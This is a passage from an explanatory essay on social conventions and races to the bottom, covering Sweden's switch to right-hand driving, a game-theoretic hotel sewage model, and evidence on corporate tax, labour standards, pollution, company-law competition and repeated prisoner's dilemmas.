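Committed agents' positions in a network matter as well as their numbers. On Passaro and colleagues' most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. Moving around can also help them spread their convention. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed agents who move among stationary neighbours and found that in many configurations they eventually convert everyone, though the model includes no equally stubborn opposing group. None of these mechanisms favours the better convention, so a hostile minority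 could use them to overturn a good one.

### Sweden changes sides

No committed minority could have switched Sweden to driving on the right by example, since its members would have collided head-on with the majority. But driving on the left had become a disadvantage. Baldwin reports in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that planners expected vehicle crossings at the border to rise from 1.5 million in 1955 to at least 15 million in 1970. The neighbouring countries drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so their drivers sat next to the kerb.

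Yet 83% of voters chose to keep left in a referendum in 1955. The vote was advisory, according to a government bill (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963), and in May 1963 parliament voted for the change by almost six to one. The state then spent four years making sure everybody would expect everybody else to switch at the same moment. Workers painted white road markings beside the yellow ones, and drivers had instructions to obey the yellow until the day of the change and the white from then on. According to BBC Worklife's *A 'Thrilling' Mission to Get the Swedish to Change Overnight*, the information campaign cost about 43 million of the project's 628 million kronor and put its logo on milk cartons. Officials stopped most traffic during the night, and drivers moved to the right at five in the morning, after a radio countdown.

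There were 157 minor accidents the next day, slightly fewer than on an ordinary Monday, and no deaths. Habit was a bigger problem than disobedience. Baldwin cites a survey in which the average driver had driven on the left by mistake at least once. Nearly two months after the change, 57% of the public approved of it and 20% opposed it. Baldwin wonders whether this was only "acceptance of the inevitable". It may well have been, but in a coordination game, people who believe a change is inevitable have a good reason to go along with it.

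### Announcing and punishing

The Swedish state was fully a regulator. It taxed vehicle owners to pay for the change, cleared the roads and could fine drivers. But once other drivers were on the right, it hardly needed fines to keep anyone there, because oncoming traffic was deterrent enough. As Young puts it, coordination requires no punishment of deviants because failing to coordinate "is inherently costly".

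The drivers lacked an announcement that each of them could trust the rest to follow. In principle, a motoring club could have made one, but few people would have risked their lives on others obeying it. Similarly, in the stag hunt, someone who calls out "stag" needs no power over the hunters, but must convince each of them that the other is at least 75% likely to comply. The closer an option's break-even point is to certainty, the more authority the announcer needs, even if the announcer never punishes anyone.

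In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who believes the announcement still gains by ignoring it. An authority that wants cooperation must therefore keep catching and penalising defectors as long as the temptation lasts, whereas Sweden had to organise its switch only once.

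## What is the race-to-the-bottom argument, and when does it follow?

Pessimists about decentralised systems expect competition to make the temptation to defect irresistible wherever it lasts. Their argument began as a complaint about American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices and factories are, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. States charge for incorporation, so each has a reason to offer laws that companies like.

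In 1933 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described a race "not of diligence but of laxity" among American states. He was dissenting in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about a Florida tax on chain stores. States had once limited how large a company could grow, how much it could borrow and how long it could exist. According to Brandeis, the leading industrial states gave up these limits because they thought them futile when companies could incorporate somewhere laxer, not because they thought them wrong. In 1892 the governor of New York approved a special charter for General Electric, reasoning that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey.

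After New Jersey tightened its laws under Governor Woodrow Wilson, Delaware became the favourite state for incorporation. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that incorporations brought in an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, revived Brandeis's complaint in 1974. In practice, a company's managers choose where it incorporates, so Cary argued that a state that wants the fees must please managers, and that it does so by weakening shareholders' protection against them. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted national standards. He also conceded that other states would have joined the race if Delaware had stayed out.

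In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander turned the complaint into a general theory in his essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch, a demon from an Allen Ginsberg poem, stands for competition that nobody wants and nobody can stop. In one of his examples, rats on an island with plenty of food spend their spare time making art. When food runs short, the rats that give up art to forage leave more offspring, until no artists remain. Alexander explains sweatshops, arms races and tax cuts to attract business in the same way. One competitor sacrifices something valuable to get ahead, the others do the same or are displaced, and those who remain have lost it without keeping any advantage over each other.

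In a race to the bottom, each party has a reason to drop the standard even when everyone else keeps it. Not every example in Alexander's essay fits this definition. He also imagines a country where people give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, because their fellow citizens will kill anyone who stops or who fails to enforce the rule. Those citizens are closer to the hare hunters, stuck with a bad convention, because if they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again.

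### Ten hotels on a beach

The general argument has four premises:

1. Keeping the standard costs the keeper something.
2. Most of the benefit goes to others, or customers can't see it, so the keeper doesn't earn the cost back.
3. Rivals who drop the standard can take the keeper's place.
4. Nobody can bind the rest to keep it.

Suppose ten hotels share a beach. Each can pay 3 to treat its sewage. Each hotel that does so makes the sea cleaner, which is worth 1 to every hotel, including itself. If all ten treat their sewage, each earns 10 − 3 = 7. If none do, each earns 0.

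| Hotels treating sewage | Earnings of each hotel that treats | Earnings of each hotel that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | – |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A hotel that stops treating saves 3 and loses 1 through dirtier water, so it gains 2 however many others keep treating. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and the herdsmen who overgraze a shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's story face the same problem. The first hotel to stop goes from 7 to 9. Once two others have copied it, it is back to 7, and any further defection leaves it worse off than when all ten treated. Each decision to stop raises that hotel's earnings by 2 but lowers the ten hotels' combined earnings by 7.

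### Choice and selection

So far, each owner has worked out what pays and acted on it. All ten hotels can stay in business throughout, so this version of the argument doesn't need the premise about rivals taking the keeper's place. It still assumes that owners care mainly about their own earnings. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that niceness could triumph if people were only 95% selfish.

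Nintil is right that a little concern for others can change the outcome, but how much is needed depends on the costs, the benefits and how many others benefit. In the hotel example, suppose an owner values a point earned by another hotel at a fraction w of a point earned by their own. Treating sewage costs the owner 2 after counting the benefit to their own hotel, and gives the nine others 1 each. The owner will do it if 9w is greater than 2, so w must be above 2/9, or about 22%. If 95% selfish means a w of 5%, that is too little on this beach. With the same costs and benefits per hotel, it would be enough on a beach with at least 42 hotels, because each plant would help more neighbours.

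Concern for others doesn't help if it puts the owner out of business. In the selection version, nobody needs to calculate anything. Imagine a large population of hotels, some of which always treat their sewage while the rest never do, and suppose that chance puts them together in groups of ten, each on its own beach. If a share x of all hotels treat, a hotel can expect 9x of its nine neighbours to do so. A hotel that treats then earns 9x + 1 − 3 = 9x − 2 on average, and one that doesn't earns 9x. The difference is 2 at every value of x. (On any one beach it is 3, because everyone there has the same water. The average gap across beaches is smaller because a hotel that treats always has at least one plant on its beach, its own.)

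Replicator dynamics is a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If hotels grow in proportion to their earnings, the share that treat changes at the rate

dx/dt = −2g·x(1 − x),

where g is the extra growth that each point of earnings brings. The rate is negative whenever both kinds of hotel exist, so the share falls towards zero. If each point adds 5 percentage points to a hotel's annual growth, the share that treat falls from 90% to 50% in about 22 years and to 10% in another 22. Average earnings are 7x, so they drop from 6.3 to 0.7 over the same period. Every owner might have kept to their principles throughout.

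Selection can even remove a standard that selfish owners would choose to keep. If treatment cost only 0.8, a hotel would gain by treating, since it gets back 1 in cleaner water. But a neighbour that didn't treat would get the same benefit without the cost, and so earn 0.8 more. If the hotels on one beach compete only with one another for survival, the one that treats could go out of business, even though stopping would have made it poorer.

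The selection argument assumes that rivals can take the keeper's place, which is often doubtful. A hotel with the best site in the bay might earn 5 more than its neighbours for reasons unrelated to sewage. Its owner can keep paying for treatment as long as they accept a smaller profit and nobody buys them out. Alexander himself lists surplus resources among the things that hold the process back, though he expects the surplus to run out.

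### What stops the race

A hotel no longer gains by stopping treatment if it can expect to lose more than 2 as a result. An expected sanction of that size reverses both versions of the argument, because hotels that treat then also earn more than those that don't. As with the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, the sanction itself has to be larger if some offenders escape it.

A regulator could impose it, but so could a hotel association that expels offenders from its booking system. Alexander counts students who shun cheats as a kind of government, because they have a rule and a way to enforce it. So the premise that nobody can bind the rest holds only if there is no regulator and the participants are unable or unwilling to enforce a rule themselves. Punishing offenders is a burden someone has to take on, although neighbours who will deal with one another for years may have easier ways to discourage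 defection.

The race can also stop if hotels that treat their sewage tend to have neighbours that do the same. Let a be the probability that a neighbour of a treating hotel also treats, and b the probability that a neighbour of a non-treating hotel does. A treating hotel then earns 9a − 2 on average and a non-treating one earns 9b, so treating hotels earn more when a − b is above 2/9. For example, if half of all hotels treat, and 5/8 of treating hotels' neighbours treat but only 3/8 of the others' neighbours do, treating hotels earn 3.625 on average and the others 3.375. This sorting could happen if hotels with treatment plants built next to one another and kept others out. Hotels that all compete on a single beach can't sort themselves this way.

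A third possibility is that customers pay for the standard. If guests will pay a hotel over 2 more for treating its sewage, treatment is again the better choice. Alexander uses coffee growers to show the limits of this pressure. They can't let the coffee get too bad, because buyers would notice, but they still have an incentive to use a pesticide that makes buyers sick if the buyers won't know the cause. In the hotel case, a guest who cares only about swimming in clean water can stay at the cheaper hotel next door and swim in the same sea. Information about which hotels treat their sewage will therefore help only if guests also care who is responsible, or if treatment brings a benefit that only the hotel's own guests get.

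### Competition that improves rules

Some economists think that competition between governments improves what they provide. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, started from the problem that residents have a reason to understate how much they want a public service, such as a park, in the hope of enjoying it while avoiding the tax. Where they choose to live is better evidence of what they want. A family that moves to a town with high taxes and good schools shows that it thinks the schools are worth the taxes. With enough towns to choose from, people sort themselves among them, and towns attract residents by offering what they want.

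Local governments in Tiebout's model don't try to adapt to people's preferences. Tiebout describes the successful ones as "adopted by" the economic system, so this is also an argument about selection, but here selection favours good government. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) sets out the harsher half of the argument, that competition drives out wasteful local officials just as it drives out inefficient firms.

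Tiebout explicitly assumes that people know what every town charges and provides, can move freely, and live on dividends, so that no job ties them down. He also assumes that no town's services help or harm another town. These are demanding assumptions, and two of them, full knowledge and the absence of effects on other towns, directly contradict the premise that the benefit is shared or unseen. His model therefore shows what competition can do when that premise is false. It does not apply when, for example, a town keeps its taxes low by dumping raw sewage in a river that flows to another town.

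The same condition matters for factories. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models local officials who try to attract capital to raise wages. They choose a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. In the model, if the workers in each place are alike and decide by simple majority, they set the tax on capital at zero and their choices are the best for society as a whole. The people who would receive the higher wages would also breathe the dirtier air, so they have no reason to accept more pollution than the wages are worth to them. They do have a reason if the smoke drifts over the border. They also have one if the town relies on taxing its factories, because each new factory then brings in revenue as well as wages.

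Romano argues that company law differs from pollution that drifts across borders, because its costs and benefits fall on managers and shareholders, wherever they live. She sees no spillovers large enough to call for national rules. That leaves Cary's worry that managers choose laws at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter gave the best-known reply in 1977. Ahdieh (2009) points out in *Trapped in a Metaphor* that Winter accepted much of Cary's account. He did not dispute that states compete to please managers, or that the legal protection of shareholders was declining.

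Winter argued that managers compete too, which Cary had missed. They have to raise capital, sell their products and keep the share price high enough to deter a takeover. Investors will pay less for shares in a company whose managers are free to enrich themselves, so its capital will cost more and its managers may lose their jobs. Managers therefore have a reason to pick laws that investors like. Investors who accept weaker legal protection may do so because they expect to earn more when managers have more freedom.

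Winter treats investors as customers who can see what they are buying. One of Brandeis's own footnotes supports Winter. Arizona and South Dakota offered cheap charters and attracted disreputable companies. Investors grew wary of companies incorporated there, and founders soon began avoiding both states.

Later scholars turned Winter's reply into a theory that states race to the top. Ahdieh notes that Winter did not use the phrase in 1977. Winter adopted it in 1982, but by 1989 he was much surer that Cary was wrong than that Delaware was leading a race to the top, and he suggested a "leisurely walk" instead. Ahdieh thinks competition between states delivers whatever managers want, which depends on how well the capital markets discipline them. It seems right to separate these two questions, and doing so makes the direction of the race depend on the capital markets rather than on competition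 between states.

Even if Winter's argument answers Cary, it does not answer Brandeis. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for a badly governed company, but Brandeis was worried about what giant corporations did to independent shopkeepers, employees and democracy. Limits on corporate size largely benefit people other than shareholders, and investors don't pay extra for a company that is legally barred from growing, so the capital market gives managers no reason to preserve those limits. Romano's claim that there are no significant spillovers is plausible for rules about how managers treat shareholders, but the laws whose disappearance Brandeis described also limited corporate size.

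This disagreement also shows why a falling standard is weak evidence of a race to the bottom. Suppose the sea dispersed sewage so well that each treatment plant was worth only 0.2 to each hotel. Each plant would then cost 3 but bring the ten hotels a total of 2, so they would all be better off without any plants. Someone who only saw the ten hotels shut down their plants couldn't tell this case from the original one without finding out how much the standard was worth, and to whom.

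### Regulators compete too

A town council could fine the beach hotels for untreated sewage. But if the hotels can move to another town, the council is under the same pressure as the hotels were. If the coast has ten towns, and each loses 3 in business by enforcing a rule that is worth 1 to every town, the table above applies to them unchanged. A national government could bind all ten towns, but it may be competing with other countries for the same hotels.

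CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) argues that American company law is already caught in this way. It says the competition can produce only deregulation, and that voters cannot impose meaningful rules on corporations until they end the competition, which it considers nearly impossible politically. The obstacle in the United States is political because Congress could set the national standards Cary asked for. Competing national governments have no such body above them, so they would need some way to bind themselves.

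Alexander argues that governments can fall into the same traps as the firms they regulate, because they consist of people who compete for votes, jobs and promotions. The regress would end only with a ruler who had permanently won every competition and so was free of these traps. Alexander thinks this argument for monarchy is underrated, though he admits that monarchy risks producing a Stalin. The argument fails on its own terms, because even a monarch depends on generals and officials who could back a rival, and has to keep them satisfied.

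In its strongest form, the race-to-the-bottom argument implies that appointing a regulator would never help. If competition always destroyed costly standards, governments could not maintain any, because they compete too. But governments do maintain some, so at least one of the argument's premises must sometimes fail for them.

Governments can sometimes bring this about by choosing what their rules apply to. In *Liggett v. Lee*, the Supreme Court struck down an extra tax on chains with stores in more than one county but let Florida tax chain stores more heavily than independent ones. That tax applied to stores in Florida, so a chain could not escape it by incorporating in Delaware, only by giving up its Florida customers. The old limits on company size applied only to companies incorporated in the state, so a company could avoid them by incorporating elsewhere and still sell to the same people.

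## Do races to the bottom happen?

National governments compete with no regulator above them, so their record is a good test of the race-to-the-bottom argument. Falling standards are weak evidence of a race unless there are also signs that governments cut them because their competitors did.

### Corporate tax

Companies can move factories to a low-tax country. They can also move profits there on paper, for example by having a local subsidiary own the patents that the rest of the group pays to use. If the race-to-the-bottom argument is right, countries will keep cutting their tax rates to attract both.

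The average statutory corporate tax rate (the rate written into law) fell from 40.2% in 1980 to 23.6% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. The set of countries in that average has changed over time, but official data show the same trend. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that hosts international tax negotiations, puts the average at 28.0% in 2000 and 21.5% in 2019 in its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026). The fall has since stopped, and the average was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

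Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, estimated how 21 OECD countries reacted to one another's rates between 1982 and 1999. They found reactions only between countries without capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders. In their model, the removal of those controls explains almost all of the fall in rates. This is much better evidence of competition than the fall itself, because if governments had merely come to believe in lower taxes, those with capital controls could have copied their neighbours too.

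Crivelli, De Mooij and Keen (2015), in *Base erosion, profit-shifting and developing countries*, report that reaction as a cut of 7 percentage points for every 10 points that other countries cut. Reactions of this size amplify a cut without driving rates to zero. Suppose every country cuts its rate by 3 points for domestic reasons. Each then reacts to the others' cuts by cutting another 2.1 points, then 1.47, and so on. Each country's total cut approaches 10 points, more than three times the original cut.

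In *Corporate tax competition*, Heimberger (2021) pooled 604 estimates from 33 studies and also found signs of competition, although the results depended on how each study weighted one country's influence on another. But Troeger argues in *Tax Competition and the Myth of the 'Race to the Bottom'* that most OECD countries have felt only minor effects since the mid-1980s.

Revenue figures partly support the dissenters. Corporate tax rose from an average of 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). In low-income countries it grew from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%. Fuest, Hugger and Wildgruber's *Why Is Corporate Tax Revenue Stable While Tax Rates Fall?* (2022) used company accounts from 1995 to 2016 and found that revenue in OECD countries had held up because a large rise in profits made up for the lower rates.

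So governments have kept the ability to tax companies, contrary to the most pessimistic predictions. But competition may still have cost them money, even though revenue was stable. If profits had stayed the same, the fall in the average rate from 28% to 21.2% would have cut revenue by about a quarter. Unless the lower rates caused the boom in profits, governments would have collected more if they had all kept the old rates.

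Governments may also have kept cutting corporate taxes since rate cuts paused in 2020, by narrowing the tax base, the part of a company's profit that they tax. Ducept, Godar and Parrinello (2025), in *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition*, counted 295 corporate tax reforms in the European Union between 2014 and 2022, of which 254 changed the base. Excluding anti-avoidance rules that came from the EU or the OECD, two-thirds of the base reforms narrowed it, often with tax breaks for investment or research. The share of profits that multinationals paid in tax fell from 20.8% to 18.1%, faster than the statutory rate. Reforms explain 1.5 of those 2.7 points. Governments also reacted to each other. For every point by which a country's rate exceeded the average of the other members, it was 15% more likely to cut.

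### A minimum tax without a world government

In October 2021 almost 140 countries and territories endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with revenues of at least €750 million. Nobody can force a country to adopt it, but countries that do can collect the difference when another country taxes a multinational's profits at less than 15%.

Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The tax is €10 million short of the minimum.

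1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect the €10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, Germany can collect the money, because the group has its headquarters there.
3. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

The company pays €15 million in every case. (The real calculation exempts some profit where a company has staff and equipment.) Charging 5% no longer helps the low-tax country attract the company, and only gives €10 million to another country's treasury. Once enough other countries have adopted the rules, a tax haven does better by charging the full 15%.

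Many havens have drawn that conclusion. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) reports that by January 2026 more than 55 jurisdictions had implemented the minimum tax. Of these, 46 had a domestic top-up tax, including most jurisdictions with low taxes or none. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. Ireland's government expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The minimum tax can't explain much of the pause in rate cuts, though, because the pause began in 2020 and no country applied the tax until 2024.

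The United States has obtained an exemption. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and Congress drafted heavy taxes on income flowing to countries that tried to top up the taxes of American companies. France and Germany conceded that June. In January 2026 the 147 members of the negotiating group agreed that neither the United States nor third countries would apply the international top-up rules to American groups. These groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them, as the accounting firm EY (2026) points out.

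The United States has its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, but Bruegel explains that it applies to a company's worldwide average tax rate. A company that earns $100 million tax-free in one country and $100 million taxed at 28% in another has an average rate of 14%, just enough to avoid the American tax. The global rules apply to each country separately, so they would have required $15 million on the untaxed profit.

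The January deal also lets all governments give certain tax breaks without triggering a top-up, up to a limit based on a company's payroll or equipment. Nobody has published a full estimate of how much competition this will bring back. The minimum tax therefore limits one kind of competition, with an exception for the United States and some room for incentives. It still shows that competing governments can bind one another without a regulator, by changing what each gains from undercutting the others. The method relies on the participants' power to impose costs on a defector, and the United States could threaten to impose higher ones in return.

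### Labour standards

According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, countries competing for investment or exports will weaken union rights and job protection together, because both can raise labour costs. Protection of union rights deteriorated in many countries from the 1980s, while trade and foreign investment grew. Researchers disagree about whether competition caused this deterioration.

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. The effect was stronger in enforcement than in law, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak. A government that wants to please investors can stop enforcing a law without repealing it, which attracts less attention.

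*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, an earlier draft by Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), used a somewhat different sample of 148 developing countries. It relied on an index of 37 kinds of violation, such as restrictions on strikes, and assumed that governments watch large economies most closely. When standards elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, a country lowered its own by 3.8%, which is a small response. Davies and Vadlamannati also point out that a race can start even if weaker standards attract no investment, as long as politicians believe that they do.

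Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, object that such studies lump improvements and deteriorations together, so countries copying each other's improvements would appear to confirm a race to the bottom. They therefore looked only at countries whose competitors' practices had got worse in the previous year. They also measured competition more carefully, by giving most weight to rivals that export similar products in large volumes. China's clothing industry, for instance, puts more competitive pressure on Cambodia's than the reverse.

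They found no race to the bottom. In data on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, a country's estimated response to deteriorating standards among its competitors was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. In separate data on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, it was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and a race would require a clearly positive number. A weak sign of a race appeared only when they sorted exports into ten broad categories, which makes a country that sells cork look like a competitor of one that sells steel. They also found no evidence that competition stops countries from improving their standards.

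The two teams could both be right, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for competition over export markets and Davies and Vadlamannati tested for competition over foreign investment. Olney (2013) also found that countries competing for investment undercut each other, in laws that protect employees from dismissal, and that weaker protection attracted foreign companies. Im and McLaren (2021), however, found no strong effect of globalisation in preliminary data. They argue that theory doesn't predict one either, because stronger labour rights transfer income from foreign companies to local workers, so a country that hosts many foreign companies can gain from strengthening those rights. On balance, there is some evidence of a modest race for investment, mostly in enforcement, and little evidence of a race for exports.

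### Pollution

Factories could escape strict environmental rules by moving to places with lax ones, known as pollution havens, and governments could relax their own rules to keep the factories. Strict rules push some polluting industry away. The US Clean Air Act puts heavier demands on counties that fail national air-quality standards. In 2002, the economist Michael Greenstone used 1.75 million factory records to compare failing and passing counties. He estimated that failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to passing counties, in the first 15 years of the policy. Some of those jobs moved to passing counties, so the national loss was smaller.

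Moving abroad is harder for a firm than moving to the next county. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986, and found that net imports grew most in the industries where pollution-control costs had risen most. But Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2017 review that environmental rules have little effect on trade and the location of factories compared with transport costs, closeness to customers and the quality of local workers.

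American regulators also did not give up their rules to keep factories at home. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker calculated in 2018 that air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output grew substantially. Most of the reduction came from making the same products with less pollution. If companies had achieved it by moving dirty production abroad, American factories would have switched to making cleaner kinds of products. Shapiro and Walker attribute most of the reduction to stricter regulation.

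Davies and Vadlamannati describe earlier research on environmental policy as broadly consistent with a race to the bottom, because it found that governments influence one another. But that influence can also make rules stricter. In one of the studies they cite, Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found that American states tightened their rules when neighbours that were already strict tightened theirs, but responded little to changes in lax states.

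The American record is a limited test for two reasons. First, federal law restricts how far the states can undercut one another, so the record is better evidence about competition between the United States and other countries than about competition among the states. Second, smog mostly stays near the factory, whereas most of the harm from a country's carbon emissions falls on foreigners, so voters have a weaker reason to accept the cost of reducing carbon emissions.

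### Company law

If ease of movement were enough to cause a race to the bottom, there should be one in company law. William Cary's complaint that Delaware favours managers over shareholders can be tested, because if he is right, investors should pay less for Delaware companies than for similar companies elsewhere.

In 2001 the legal scholar Robert Daines tested whether American public companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than others, using data from 1981 to 1996. He measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies had a higher Q than others of similar size, profitability and industry. Guhan Subramanian re-examined the question in 2004 and found the advantage only among small companies, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no Delaware advantage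 in any year from 1991 to 2002.

Neither of them found the discount that Cary's complaint implies. However, better-run companies may prefer Delaware, which would hide any harm its law does. And if a race had weakened shareholders' protection equally in every state, Delaware companies would look no worse than the rest. Share prices also don't measure the effect of giant companies on everyone else, which was Brandeis's concern.

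Recent events fit Cary's account better than those studies do. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025, with other companies threatening to follow, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. If investors dislike the change, the share prices of companies incorporated in Delaware should eventually reflect that.

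### When strict rules spread

Competition can also raise standards. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to avoid losing such a large market. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to California's level and let California set stricter limits again.

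A manufacturer facing a strict rule in one market can make a separate version for that market or sell the strict version everywhere. Suppose compliance adds €20 to the cost of each unit, and keeping a second version in production costs €5 million a year. If the company sells 100,000 units a year outside the strict market, upgrading them all costs €2 million, so it will sell the strict version everywhere. If it sells 400,000, upgrading costs €8 million, so it will keep two versions. Once a company has upgraded everywhere, the same rule at home would add nothing to its costs but would raise those of local rivals that haven't upgraded, which gives it a reason to lobby for a rule it would otherwise have lobbied against.

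The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012. The European Union regulates its own market, and companies then apply its rules worldwide, even where no other government has adopted them. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights to customers everywhere. For this effect to occur, Bradford argues, the market must be large, its regulator must be able to enforce strict rules, and the rules must cover something that can't move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper for companies to follow one standard than several.

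Many rules don't meet these conditions. Websites can show privacy notices only to Europeans at little cost. A customs officer can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from a shirt whether the workers who sewed it were free to join a union. Buyers can still put pressure on suppliers, and Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi mention research on whether exporting countries adopt the better labour standards of the countries they sell to. Governments can also make access to their market depend on how a product was made, as the EU has begun to do with a carbon charge on imported steel and cement.

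The effect also spreads whatever rule the large market has, including a bad one, and it needs a regulator to set that rule in the first place. California can set its own exhaust limits only with federal permission. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked that permission for several of the state's newest rules on cars and lorries, and the state sued.

### Why tax fell furthest

Corporate tax fits the assumptions of the race-to-the-bottom argument better than the other cases do. Most of the difference comes from how easily a company can escape the rule while keeping its customers, and from who loses when the rule weakens.

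| Standard | How can a company escape it? | Who loses if it weakens? | Did it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | By shifting profits on paper, or by moving investment | Other taxpayers and users of public services | Yes, by about two-fifths since 1980 |
| Labour rights | By moving production | Workers | In many countries, but the role of competition is disputed |
| Pollution limits | By moving production | Mostly people nearby | Not in the United States from 1990 to 2008 |
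| Company law | By changing its state of incorporation | Shareholders first | No clear loss to shareholders up to 2002 |
| Product rules in a large market | Only by giving up that market | Consumers and people nearby | No, strict rules often spread |

Ease of escape can't be the whole explanation, since a company can change its state of incorporation at least as easily as it can shift its profits. But if Ralph Winter was right, managers who choose bad company law bear part of the loss through a lower share price. Investors don't pay more for a company's shares because it pays a lot of tax, so tax fits the premise that the benefit of a standard goes mostly to others. Air pollution also harms people other than the polluter, but moving a steelworks is expensive, and the people who live near it can vote.

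Labour rights fall in between. Clothing factories are easier to move than steelworks, and workers in many countries with weak standards have little say in politics. Lax enforcement is also harder for outsiders to notice than a change in the law, which may be why Davies and Vadlamannati found the most competition in enforcement.

Five cases are too few to establish a general law, and other explanations could fit them. But the pattern suggests that governments can protect a standard as Florida protected its chain-store tax, by tying it to something companies can't move. Some have tried this with taxes on profits. Another part of the 2021 agreement would have let countries tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits based on where their customers are. The United States suspended its participation in talks on that part in January 2025 and has threatened tariffs against countries that tax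 digital companies this way on their own.

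## Why would anyone keep a norm that costs them something?

The United States can threaten other countries with tariffs because it will still be trading with them next year. The two academics who swap houses have similar leverage over each other if they may want to swap again. Leaving the kitchen dirty saves one of them an afternoon's work, but the other will remember it when deciding whether to swap next summer.

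### Retaliation

Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ, the continuation probability, that the same two players will play another. Both follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every later round. Each then earns 2 in the first round, 2 more if there is a second, and so on. On average this adds up to

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

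A player who defects straight away gets 3 in that round, but only 1 in each later round because both players now defect for good:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. The defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, and at δ = 0.8 there are four later rounds on average. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because the expected payoffs from that point on are the same.

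The threat is also credible, because once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and the best reply is to defect. Cooperation is therefore self-enforcing between two selfish players if they are likely enough to meet again.

The general version of this result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. If players can see what the others have done and are very likely to keep meeting, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more on average than they could secure on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 point a round by always defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so it can be an equilibrium. So can a repeating three-round cycle in which both players cooperate twice and then Player 1 defects while Player 2 cooperates. Player 1 averages 2.33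 points a round and Player 2 averages 1.33. Player 2 accepts this because refusing would bring permanent retaliation and only 1 point a round.

Endless mutual defection is an equilibrium as well, however high δ is. A player who expects the other to defect forever has nothing to gain by cooperating. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players' expectations still have to select it. The total payoffs at δ = 0.8 show the problem they face:

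| | Player 2 follows the harsh rule | Player 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows the harsh rule | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| Player 1 always defects | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. The harsh rule is the better choice if the probability that the other player follows it is more than 1/4. For other values of δ, the break-even probability is (1 − δ)/δ. It is 2/3 at δ = 0.6, and at δ = 1/2 a player would have to be certain that the other will follow the rule just to break even.

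A whole society can settle on a bad equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of uniformly corrupt societies, where corruption persists even when it brings the society close to collapse.

### Last rounds and mistakes

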